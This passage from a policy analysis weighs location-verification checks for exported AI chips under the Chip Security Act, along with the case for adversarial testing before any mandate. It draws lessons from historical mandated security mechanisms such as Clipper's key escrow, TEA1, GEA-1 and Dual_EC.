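The claim of openness depends on choices Commerce has not made. The June text requires an unclassified report but lets officials add a classified annex, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the mechanism's design or code. A company could run the process entirely on its own servers, with software no outsider had examined.

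The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but the bill doesn't guarantee this. Both versions allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip, and to require companies to supply that information. The Action Fund is right that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power consumption, which can indicate when a company is training a model. But a foreign buyer may feel differently about giving information to the US government than to a supplier.

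To reassure lawful owners, the Action Fund says that the owner would control the software. A smuggler who holds the chip would then control it too. The check can still work, because if the smuggler turns the software off, the chip stops responding and BIS can ask why. But the more control a design gives lawful owners, the more it relies on investigators to follow up missing or suspicious responses, and BIS has few investigators.

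### What CSET's study found

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined the case for location checks in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They compared five categories of methods, and only in-person inspections and pings met all four of their criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between pings and inspections, the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET therefore favours a ping-based system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

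This is good evidence about relative cost, because a result that holds across millions of combinations of assumptions is unlikely to depend on one doubtful figure. It is weaker evidence about security, because a simulation cannot reveal a flaw in software that nobody has attacked. If smugglers found a way to make diverted chips pass the check, pings would detect fewer chips per dollar, and inspections might become the better choice.

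CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and impose costs on smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they have "significant shortcomings" which have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying coverage of CSET's work, reports that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and that they cannot show who is using a chip. It also relays a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's presence at an approved site, so a method can evidently meet CSET's security criterion without being secure against every opponent.

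An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country, which is the question in the June text, but it is harder to achieve than it sounds. By the formula given earlier, a reply can place a chip within 20 miles (about 32 km) only if it returns in roughly a third of a millisecond. The server must therefore be in the same area as the chip, and the chip has very little time to sign its reply. The Action Fund's more modest figure of about 50 miles allows 0.8 milliseconds.

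CSET's recommendations are also more cautious than simply requiring pings now. CSET suggests that, if policymakers go ahead, BIS should at first let each company choose its own method, so that industry can develop, test and evaluate solutions. After testing, BIS could mandate the methods that worked best or keep the flexible approach. CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and having a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The June text allows Commerce to do most of this but doesn't require it to.

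### Whether imperfect checks still hurt smugglers

Even a check that some smugglers can beat may be worth having. In the CSET interview, Feldgoise said that the check shows investigators which chips are not where they should be and forces smugglers to spend money on getting around it. The aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since nobody expects to stop every smuggled chip.

Location checks could deter smugglers by raising their expected losses. AI Frontiers mentions a market vendor in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment of chips worth over $100 million. Suppose investigators catch 5% of such shipments today, and location checks raise that to 20%. The expected loss on a $100 million shipment rises from $5 million to $20 million, before any fine or prison sentence. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Feldgoise said that the checks might deter some smugglers,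 but that exactly how much smuggling they would prevent is unknowable.

Most of the extra risk would fall on intermediaries. American investigators can do little to recover a chip once it is in China, but when they learn it is missing, they can look into the last company that was supposed to have it. A reseller in Singapore or Malaysia that hopes to keep buying Nvidia chips has much more to lose from that scrutiny than a front company that planned to close after one large deal.

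The argument weakens if smugglers can spread the cost of beating the check over many chips. Suppose a team must spend $5 million to find a flaw and develop a way to exploit it. If the method works on 100 chips, it costs $50,000 per chip, more than the roughly $34,000 Megaspeed appears to have paid for each chip. If it is a class break that works on 100,000 chips, it costs $50 per chip. Large smuggling rings, the main target of enforcement, are also best able to spread the cost. The manufacturer could fix the flaw and make them start again, but only after someone had noticed it.

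So the value of an imperfect check depends heavily on the cost of circumventing it at scale. Under the June text, Commerce would have to estimate that cost within two years, up to a year after companies had to comply. If the estimate turned out to be very low, Congress would have required a check that caught only small smugglers.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters' strongest reason to accept that risk is that delay also does harm, because it lets smuggling continue. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and concludes that another feasibility study would be an unnecessary delay. At that rate, extending the deadline from 180 days to one year allows smugglers to move about 70,000 more chips. At the rate implied by the estimate of 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, it allows them to move over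 110,000 more.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the checks would have stopped every smuggled chip. If they had stopped one in five, the extra six months would account for roughly 14,000 to 23,000 chips. That is still a lot of computing power, and it is hard to recover later. The requirement would apply to chips on export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover those already hidden in China.

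Rehman thinks the deadlines in the March committee version are far too long, because some fall after the date by which Rehman expects transformative AI. Under the June text, Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require enhanced mechanisms. Anyone who expects the decisive period of AI development to come before then has good reason to prefer a weak check in 2027 to a strong one in 2030. The 180-day deadline, however, may have been too ambitious. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS implementation guide for policymakers, Avellar selects methods that would take about a year to put in place, which fits the June timetable better.

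Supporters also argue that delay harms legitimate exporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without a way to verify where chips are, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages other countries to buy Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. BIS took the broad approach in November 2026, when it issued rules requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the server company International Computer Concepts, complained that honest customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of compliance. Rudometkin said his company would readily adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get approval.

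Rudometkin is only one seller, but he reacted as the argument predicts. The June text does not guarantee the exchange he wants. It only requires Commerce to include in its report any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry a security mechanism.

Nvidia has decided to make its tool compulsory for some foreign cloud providers, which makes a law seem less urgent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and server data to assess where chips are. If the industry is already deploying location checks, waiting for a law is less risky than it was in 2025. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when providers must comply, which chips the rule covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. The tool's signed reports are also available only on Nvidia's newer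 Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A law could cover older models and other manufacturers, and Nvidia could not withdraw it.

Trade associations want the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, but they oppose the law that would lead to such a deployment. The Action Fund fairly calls this a Catch-22. The complaint doesn't apply to an adversarial test, because that needs only a working prototype and some chips to attack. The Action Fund says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips, so reviewers could start on those during the 210 days Commerce would have for its first report.

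## The view that independent testing should come before any mandate

Supporters of a third view would let a government require a security mechanism in AI chips, provided that independent attackers have first tried to defeat it. A prototype running on an H100 shows that the mechanism works when nobody is attacking it, and they think that is too little to justify ordering it into every exported chip. Their argument has four premises:

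1. Designers miss flaws that outsiders find.
2. A flaw in hardware already in use is slow or impossible to repair.
3. A mandate takes away the buyer's choice to avoid the product.
4. A test before the mandate costs less than a failure after it.

Each premise meets a serious objection, and the objections are stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

### What a clean report is worth

AI chips already contain many of the parts that a mandated mechanism would use, but engineers designed those parts mainly to protect the chip's user, not to resist attacks by that user. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call it "essential to rigorously test these components", including trusted execution environments. They add that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on the chips used to train AI. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws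 hundreds of watts and must shed that heat through any enclosure around it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that commercial security features are not usually meant to stop a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. Engineers who did not design for a hostile owner are badly placed to notice all the ways such an owner could attack the chip.

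But no test proves a mechanism secure. Suppose that half of all designs have a serious flaw and that reviewers find such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of 100 designs, they would catch 30 of the 50 flawed ones and pass the other 20 along with the 50 sound ones. A design that passed would still have a 20 in 70 chance, about 29%, of having a serious flaw. If reviewers found serious flaws only 20% of the time, the figure would be 44%, only slightly below the 50% chance before the review. These rates are invented, but they show why a failed review is much more informative than a passed one.

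### Whether a flaw can wait for a repair

The second premise is weak for a ping-based check, because its software can be updated, but much stronger for designs built into the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would separately check that the chip's authorisation was up to date. An off-switch in firmware would be quicker to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. Using thousands of blocks avoids that weakness, but if the blocks share a design, a flaw in it would affect all of them, and no update could change the circuitry.

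O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years and that a new generation appears about every two. A hardware flaw discovered just after a generation went on sale could remain in new chips for two years and in working chips for up to five, if the next generation corrects it. That is optimistic if a major redesign takes two to three years.

CNAS would include a hardened security module that stops the chip from running unless its firmware is current, so users would have to install repairs. This would help with most firmware flaws, but not with a flaw in the module itself. The module would also let someone other than the owner stop the chip, which Nvidia objects to.

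Updates can't fix every security failure, even in a ping-based location check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify theft of the device key as the main security problem for location checks. An update can't make a leaked key secret again, even if it corrects the code that uses the key.

### Buyers who cannot refuse, and companies that can stall

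If every American AI chip must contain the same mechanism, a company that learns of a flaw in it can't switch to an American competitor's chip, as it could with an ordinary product. It could avoid the mechanism only by buying foreign chips, and in 2025 Transformer described China's as still far behind in quality and scale. Using the same mechanism everywhere also helps attackers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if chips varied in design, someone who defeated one design could attack only a fraction of them. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows several methods, so this argument applies most to a mandate that names a single one.

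Because buyers can't refuse a mandated mechanism, supporters of testing put the burden of proof on the government. Opponents of a mandate can exploit this by always asking for one more test. Chip companies have a further advantage. O'Gara and colleagues expect that anti-tamper methods on AI chips may be difficult to test without the designers' cooperation. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but results from an FPGA are weaker evidence about the AI chip itself.

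Whether companies cooperate with the review depends partly on what happens if it is late. If the mandate cannot start until reviewers approve the mechanism, a company that dislikes the mandate can delay it by withholding chips and documents. That company would have a strong reason to help reviewers look for flaws if the mandate instead started on a fixed date unless they had found a serious one.

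### Whether the test is worth the delay

The test itself is cheap. If reviewers ruined 100 chips and the government employed ten specialists for six months, the total would be about $4.6 million, plus the cost of a laboratory. This assumes roughly $34,000 per chip, the price Megaspeed appears to have paid, and $240,000 a year per specialist, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for new export-control staff.

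Delay is far more expensive. A six-month delay would let through at least 14,000 chips by the low estimate, worth nearly $500 million at the same price. People who want location checks now are therefore right to worry more about the delay than about the money.

A simple calculation shows when the months are worth losing. Let *D* be the delay that the test causes, and *T* the time for which smugglers could use a flaw before someone repaired it. Let *p* be the chance that the mechanism has such a flaw and that reviewers catch it in time to fix it. If a working check stops *s* smuggled chips a month and a broken one stops none, waiting costs *s* × *D* chips, while testing saves *p* × *s* × *T* on average. The amount of smuggling cancels out, and the test is worth the delay when

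*p* > *D* / *T*

A six-month delay is justified if *p* is above 25% for a flaw that would have stayed open for two years, or above 10% for a hardware flaw that would have stayed open for five. It is never justified for a flaw that the manufacturer would have repaired within a month.

This seems to favour mandating a ping at once and patching it later, but a quick patch doesn't guarantee a small *T*. *T* is measured from when smugglers begin using the flaw, which may be long before the manufacturer hears of it, because smugglers who can beat a check have good reason to keep quiet. The calculation also leaves out harm to lawful owners, which is probably minor for a ping but could outweigh everything else for usage licensing.

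Testing can also add no delay if reviewers attack a prototype during the year that the June text allows before the requirement takes effect. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that location checks could take as little as six months to implement, so engineers could respond to the reviewers' findings before the deadline. Without a delay, any realistic chance of catching a serious flaw would justify the test.

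For mechanisms that need more time, governments could use inspectors in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements between states, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, whereas most of the verification methods they survey need years of research. Inspections require access and money, but they don't depend on a secret inside the chip.

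### Testing before a law, or before anyone relies on it

CNAS has one of the more detailed plans for testing, which would introduce the mechanisms in stages. It distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care who notices. The Commerce Department would license exports to different places according to the chip's security features, and would rely on a mechanism in more adversarial settings only as testing justified it.

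The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red teams and bug bounties. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips, which would not have to wait for a new mechanism. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

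CNAS does not want the mandate to wait for all this, however. It wants the mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-centre chips, and argues that once the government has mandated them they "need not be used immediately". This amounts to requiring tests before anyone relies on the mechanisms, which is a weaker condition than requiring them before the mandate. The difference is small for a ping but large for the operating licences CNAS has in mind, because intruders can exploit a dormant function, as they did at Vodafone Greece.

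Researchers at RAND, another think tank, proposed their own mechanisms in 2024. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Gabriel Kulp and others suggested usage licensing and a "fixed set", which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Kulp, writing in a personal capacity, also co-authored the O'Gara paper, which calls for rigorous testing. That paper also gives some support to the other side. Manufacturers are producing ever more chips without such mechanisms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that these chips will be harder to govern later.

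CSIS comes closer to the full conditional view by proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a review before any mandate, partly to separate credible technology from "unproven startup claims". CSIS also notes that the original bill did not specify how officials would verify a chip's location if someone compromised its trusted execution environment. A red team might well start with that gap, but CSIS describes the review mainly in terms of standards and feasibility. CSET's advice to mandate particular methods only after testing is a milder version of the same position.

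Other proposals replace the blanket mandate with an incentive. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would lower the 1,700-chip limit on certain small exports, but let sellers ship up to the original limit if the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS and other agencies. CNAS (2024), in a December follow-up, proposed exempting hardware with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions. Such schemes leave buyers more choice and give manufacturers a commercial reason to submit to tests. Someone would still need to attack the chips, because a certificate based on a list of features could miss the same flaws as any other certification.

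### The industry's letter of July 2025

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to consider alternatives to the Chip Security Act. According to Transformer, they asked for NIST to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process". They may have been asking for adversarial testing or trying to cause delay.

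Part of the letter supports the first reading. The associations complained that nobody had tested the proposed requirements against attackers, and that demonstrations in controlled settings do not reflect the complexity of large-scale use. They also wanted evidence of reliability, which is a reasonable but separate request. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip's tamper sensor misfired once a century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about two false alarms a week. Engineers would discover this in a long trial under normal conditions, but a red team might never notice it.

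The rest of the letter suggests that the aim is delay. The associations proposed no deadline, offered reviewers no chips or designs, and did not promise to accept a mandate if the mechanism passed. They called writing technology requirements into law a last resort. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls such demands for further study a "delay tactic" and points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". If so, studying feasibility alone would add little, but an adversarial test would still be useful.

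Overall, the associations asked for an open-ended engineering review that could have included an attack but didn't have to. It doesn't help their case that in March 2026, eight months after the letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association was still calling the mechanisms "untested", although its members design and make the chips and were better placed than almost anyone to arrange a test. Congress could find out what the associations want by offering a six-month adversarial review with a fixed end date and asking them to supply the hardware.

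### Five questions of fact

Part of the disagreement between the three views is about values, such as how much control a government should have over a privately owned chip. The rest turns on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Does the history of key escrow apply to AI chips? Opponents of any mandate rely on that history, while supporters of location checks reply that a ping has no master key to steal.
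2. Does the history of copy protection apply? There, too, the owner of the device was often the attacker. But a pirate who unlocks one film can copy it endlessly, and nobody can copy a smuggled chip.
3. Can a chip keep a secret from the person who holds it? If capable smugglers can extract device keys cheaply and in large numbers, a mandatory ping will catch mainly small operators, and a review will only confirm it.
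4. Does review before deployment find the serious flaws? If it usually does, *p* is high for a flawed design and a delay can be worthwhile. If it rarely does, testing first gives smugglers more time and the public false confidence.
5. Does openness help or harm? Publishing a mechanism's design lets more people look for flaws, including the smugglers it is meant to stop, and the answer affects who can review it and whether foreign buyers have any reason to trust the result.

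## Does the record of key escrow apply to AI chips?

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a warning against built-in controls, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a location check has little in common with it. Clipper is a well-documented case of a government asking outsiders to examine a security mechanism before most of the public could buy it. The outsiders approved the cipher and appear to have been right, but within a year another researcher found a way around the key escrow, which was the part that mattered most to the police.

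### How Clipper worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls made on an ordinary telephone. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recalls that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that the police could unlock. AT&T agreed to use it, and in return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

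The government announced the Clipper scheme in April 1993 and adopted it as a standard in February 1994. Denning and Smid stress in *Key Escrowing Today* that the standard was voluntary. The pressure to use it came mainly from export rules, which treated encryption as a munition. A company that built Clipper into its products could sell them abroad, but the government would not license exports of equally strong encryption without escrow. Clipper was therefore never strictly mandated, and Americans who disliked it could use other encryption.

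A call between two Clipper phones worked like this:

1. The phones agree on a session key, a fresh secret for that call only, and pass it to their chips.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key, a permanent secret that the government can reconstruct. It adds its serial number and a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key so that the other chip can detect a fake. It then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that is the same in every chip, and sends it to the other phone. This package is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
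3. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt anything until it has a LEAF with a valid checksum.
4. Police who are tapping the line open the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They ask two escrow agents, at first NIST and the Treasury, for that chip's unit key. Each agent holds one part, which reveals nothing on its own. With both parts, the police can recover the session key and listen to the call.

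The NSA classified the cipher, Skipjack, and the method of making the LEAF. The secrecy protected the escrow more than the caller, because anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible device without a working LEAF. It also meant buyers had to trust a cipher they could not inspect.

### The panel that approved the cipher

To reassure those buyers, the government offered outside experts access to the secret design and let them publish their conclusions. A NIST spokeswoman said that the agency had invited eleven people, who would need security clearances, and that six had declined. The five who accepted first met on 21 June 1993. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) is dated 28 July, just over five weeks later.

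The panel judged that nobody was likely to break Skipjack by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time, so a search would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as long. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost what a search of DES's keys cost in 1993. The panel also found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut.

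Brickell and colleagues said that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own design and testing process. They added some tests of their own, which NSA staff helped to program and run. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, asked for records of the review. Sobel (1993), writing for the group, reported that NIST released only a copy of the letter of invitation. Any other records would be at the NSA.

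One panel member, David Maher, worked for AT&T, where he was fitting the chip into the company's telephone device. The panel was free to publish its conclusions, but its work fell short of independent adversarial review because AT&T was selling the product and much of the evidence came from the agency that had designed the cipher.

The panel nevertheless seems to have been right about Skipjack. The government published the cipher in June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) summarised their first week of work on it in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. In about a million steps, they could break a version that left out three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (XOR is a simple way of combining bits), but they did not break Skipjack itself.

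The panel acknowledged that a strong cipher was only one part of a secure system. It promised a final report on the rest, including the LEAF and the escrow agents, once the government had finished designing them. On 3 May 1994, panel member Dorothy Denning told a congressional subcommittee that this review was still under way, but that the panel had already checked whether the LEAF could expose anyone's keys and had found no vulnerabilities (Denning 1994, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*). That check considered an outsider trying to listen to the caller, not a caller trying to disable the LEAF.

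The final report appears never to have been published. *The Metaphor Is the Key* (Froomkin, 1995), a law review article with hundreds of footnotes, cites only the first report and calls it an "interim seal of approval".

### What Blaze found

Matt Blaze was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the government announced Clipper. When NSA staff briefed the laboratory, Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half-joking, whether they could post their notes online, and the NSA agreed. A week after the notes appeared, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he left with samples of Tessera, a card for encrypting email and other data. Its chip had the same escrow function as Clipper.

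The NSA asked only that Blaze experiment with the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it. He asked if he could publish the results, and the agency again agreed. Neither side paid the other. The card was much easier to study than AT&T's phone device, because Blaze could plug it into a computer and send commands directly to the chip.

He decided to find out what stopped people from using the cipher without sending a LEAF that the police could open. The designers had blocked the obvious methods. The chip rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key, and it rejected one with even a single bit changed. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it couldn't verify those parts of the LEAF directly and had to rely on the checksum.

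The checksum had only 16 bits, so on average one random LEAF in 65,536 would pass. Blaze (1994) showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could keep testing random LEAFs on the chip until one passed. The user could then exchange encrypted messages with any legitimate device, and police who opened the LEAF would find nothing useful.

Denning and Smid put the average search at about 42 minutes, or roughly 38 milliseconds per try. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the search time. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would have taken more than five years.

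NIST explained the short checksum in a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Industry representatives had opposed any checksum, because errors on a noisy line could make the device hard to use. They accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 of these. The designers had first planned a 25-bit serial number, but increased it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could number their own chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. With a 25-bit serial number, the checksum could have been 23 bits long, and the search would have taken nearly four days.

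The weakness thus came from a negotiation about message length and serial numbers. Experts could have studied Skipjack for years without coming across it.

### NIST's reply

The *New York Times* reported the discovery on its front page. On 2 June 1994, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that government researchers had known the LEAF could be bypassed and had accepted the risk. NIST pointed out that the method did not expose anyone's messages and was too slow for telephone calls. It added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

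According to Denning and Smid, AT&T's phone device gave users no way to test law enforcement access fields (LEAFs) and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. They also said that production versions of the card could pause or lock up after too many faulty LEAFs. Most of this was fair, and Blaze had made the first two points himself.

But the government had created the system to preserve police access, and Tessera was meant for email, where a delay of 42 minutes might not matter. The designers may have accepted from the start that users could bypass the LEAF, but a month before NIST's reply, Denning had described Clipper to Congress as "guaranteeing key escrow without requiring any action on the part of users".

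Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* reported further attacks on Clipper and on other escrow designs, including one based on software.

The flaws that researchers found in Clipper had less to do with the government abandoning it than Nvidia's account implies. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but he also thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. The database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target. Clipper also required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed its export rules and given up on escrow.

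### Ciphers that export rules weakened

The government was at least open about Clipper's purpose. Buyers of some other products could not know that their encryption was weaker than it looked. One example is TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced in the mid-1990s. Police forces, emergency services, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it. ETSI shared the secret ciphers only with manufacturers and others who signed non-disclosure agreements.

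In 2021, researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, took about four months to extract the ciphers from a Motorola radio they had bought. They found that one cipher, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. By the Clipper panel's rule of thumb, losing 48 bits is equivalent to 72 years of progress in computing.

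Midnight Blue told the Dutch authorities about the weakness in TEA1 in December 2021 but did not tell the public until July 2023, to give users time to respond. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the strength of the cipher. It later published the TETRA ciphers. A small repair could not restore the missing key bits, because radios on the same network need to use the same cipher. Organisations that relied on TEA1 had to switch to another cipher or add a second layer of encryption.

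GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile internet connections, has a similar history. ETSI's own experts designed and evaluated it in 1998, and ETSI kept it secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection. To test whether the weakness could be accidental, they generated a million random designs of the same type, and none was nearly as weak. ETSI again cited export rules. It had told manufacturers years earlier to drop GEA-1 from new phones, but Beierle and colleagues still found it in several fairly recent models.

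In the 1990s, US rules imposed weak "export-grade" encryption on web software. The weakness was publicly known, but people missed its effect on users who had strong encryption. In 2015, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Inria, a French research institute, and his collaborators showed that an attacker on the network could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export mode, even though both supported much stronger encryption.

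### Access that other people took over

Dual_EC was a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The NSA designed it, and NIST approved it in 2006 as one of four options in a standard. Its output depends on two constants. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's future output from a short sample. They did not accuse anyone of doing so. NIST did not remove Dual_EC from the standard until 2014, after newspapers had reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a backdoor.

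The network equipment company Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls, with a constant of its own. In 2012, intruders changed that constant in Juniper's code, which would have let them read traffic the firewalls were meant to protect. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. Dual_EC already made a backdoor possible, so the intruders only had to replace the constant and did not need to design a backdoor themselves.

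Unauthorized people have also used wiretapping systems, as in the Greek case of 2004–05. A larger case became public in 2024, when US agencies announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies, stolen call records and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. A 1994 law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

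| Mechanism | Who required it | Review beforehand | How long the flaw lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's LEAF | Nobody, but export rules and government purchases favoured it | Five outside experts, who published findings only on the cipher | About a year after the announcement | Blaze |
| TEA1 | Export controls limited its strength, according to ETSI | No public review | More than 25 years | Midnight Blue |
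| GEA-1 | Export controls limited its strength, according to ETSI | ETSI's own experts | 23 years | Beierle and colleagues |
| Export-grade web encryption | US export rules | The weakness was deliberate and public | About 20 years | Bhargavan and collaborators |
| Dual_EC | Optional part of a NIST standard | Standards committees and public comment | A year until the warning, eight until NIST withdrew it | Shumow and Ferguson |
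| Lawful-intercept systems | Wiretapping laws, including the US law of 1994 | The NSA found problems in every switch submitted to it | Ten months of tapping in Greece; unclear in the US | Companies and investigators, after the break-ins |

Researchers found the flaws fastest when they could examine the device or its design. Blaze had a working device, and Shumow and Ferguson could read a published standard. The flaws in TEA1 and GEA-1 went unfound for decades while the designs were secret. Access was not always enough, however. The export mode in web encryption was publicly documented, yet its danger went unnoticed for about 20 years.

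These cases are evidence of how required mechanisms fail and how long a failure can go unnoticed. They can't show how often such mechanisms fail, because they are well known for having gone wrong.

### Suspicion about unexplained numbers

Unexplained choices can also damage trust in a design that is probably sound. A US standard adopted in 2000 included a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many digital signatures. The NSA supplied the curves and the "seeds" that produced them, but did not explain where the seeds came from. A fixed public procedure turned each seed into a curve, so the NSA could not design a curve directly. But the agency could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

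The NSA's Jerry Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show they were harmless. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that he had forgotten the phrase he had used. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could recover it.

In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal version of its AI model Claude had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from the phrase. Valsorda reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he had reproduced the result. This makes a backdoor much less plausible.

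The suspicion had lasted for many years, and Dual_EC had made it more reasonable. The NSA might have prevented much of it by explaining at the start how it had made the seeds. An AI chip might well use one of these curves to sign its replies to a location server, and any other unexplained number in the design could raise the same doubts. A foreign buyer would have even more reason to be suspicious than an American cryptographer. Designers can easily address these doubts if they record how they chose each number, but they may be unable to do so once they have forgotten.

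### How closely a location check resembles escrow

Supporters of location checks are right that a ping, unlike Clipper, reads no private data and creates no master key to steal. The server needs only the public keys that match the chips' private device keys, and a thief could not use those public keys to forge a reply.

That advantage depends on how the device keys get into the chips. Officers from both escrow agents watched as Clipper's unit keys were generated and programmed into the chips at a secure facility. If a manufacturer loads device keys into AI chips from outside, copies may survive in the factory, and a thief who stole one could impersonate the chip it belongs to. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own key and never release it. Reviewers would need to examine the factory's procedures to check whether the chips do this, because the published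 protocol doesn't show it.

The flaw Blaze found should not recur in a properly designed ping. In Clipper, the other caller's chip checked the LEAF but lacked the information to do it properly. A location server can check the entire signature because it has the chip's public number. Modern signatures are also hundreds of bits long, so nobody could guess a valid one. Stealing one AI chip's device key would not expose the others, because each chip would have its own, whereas every Clipper chip contained the same family key.

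How the flaw arose is more relevant. Clipper's designers shortened a security check to satisfy companies that worried about reliability. Chip companies and cloud providers have similar worries about false alarms and unreliable connections, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act makes some allowance for them. Each concession may be sensible, but together they could make the check easy to evade. Cryptographers who examined only the signature method would probably approve it, as the Clipper panel approved Skipjack. The review also has to cover how keys are loaded, the chip's firmware, the servers, and what officials do when a chip fails to respond.

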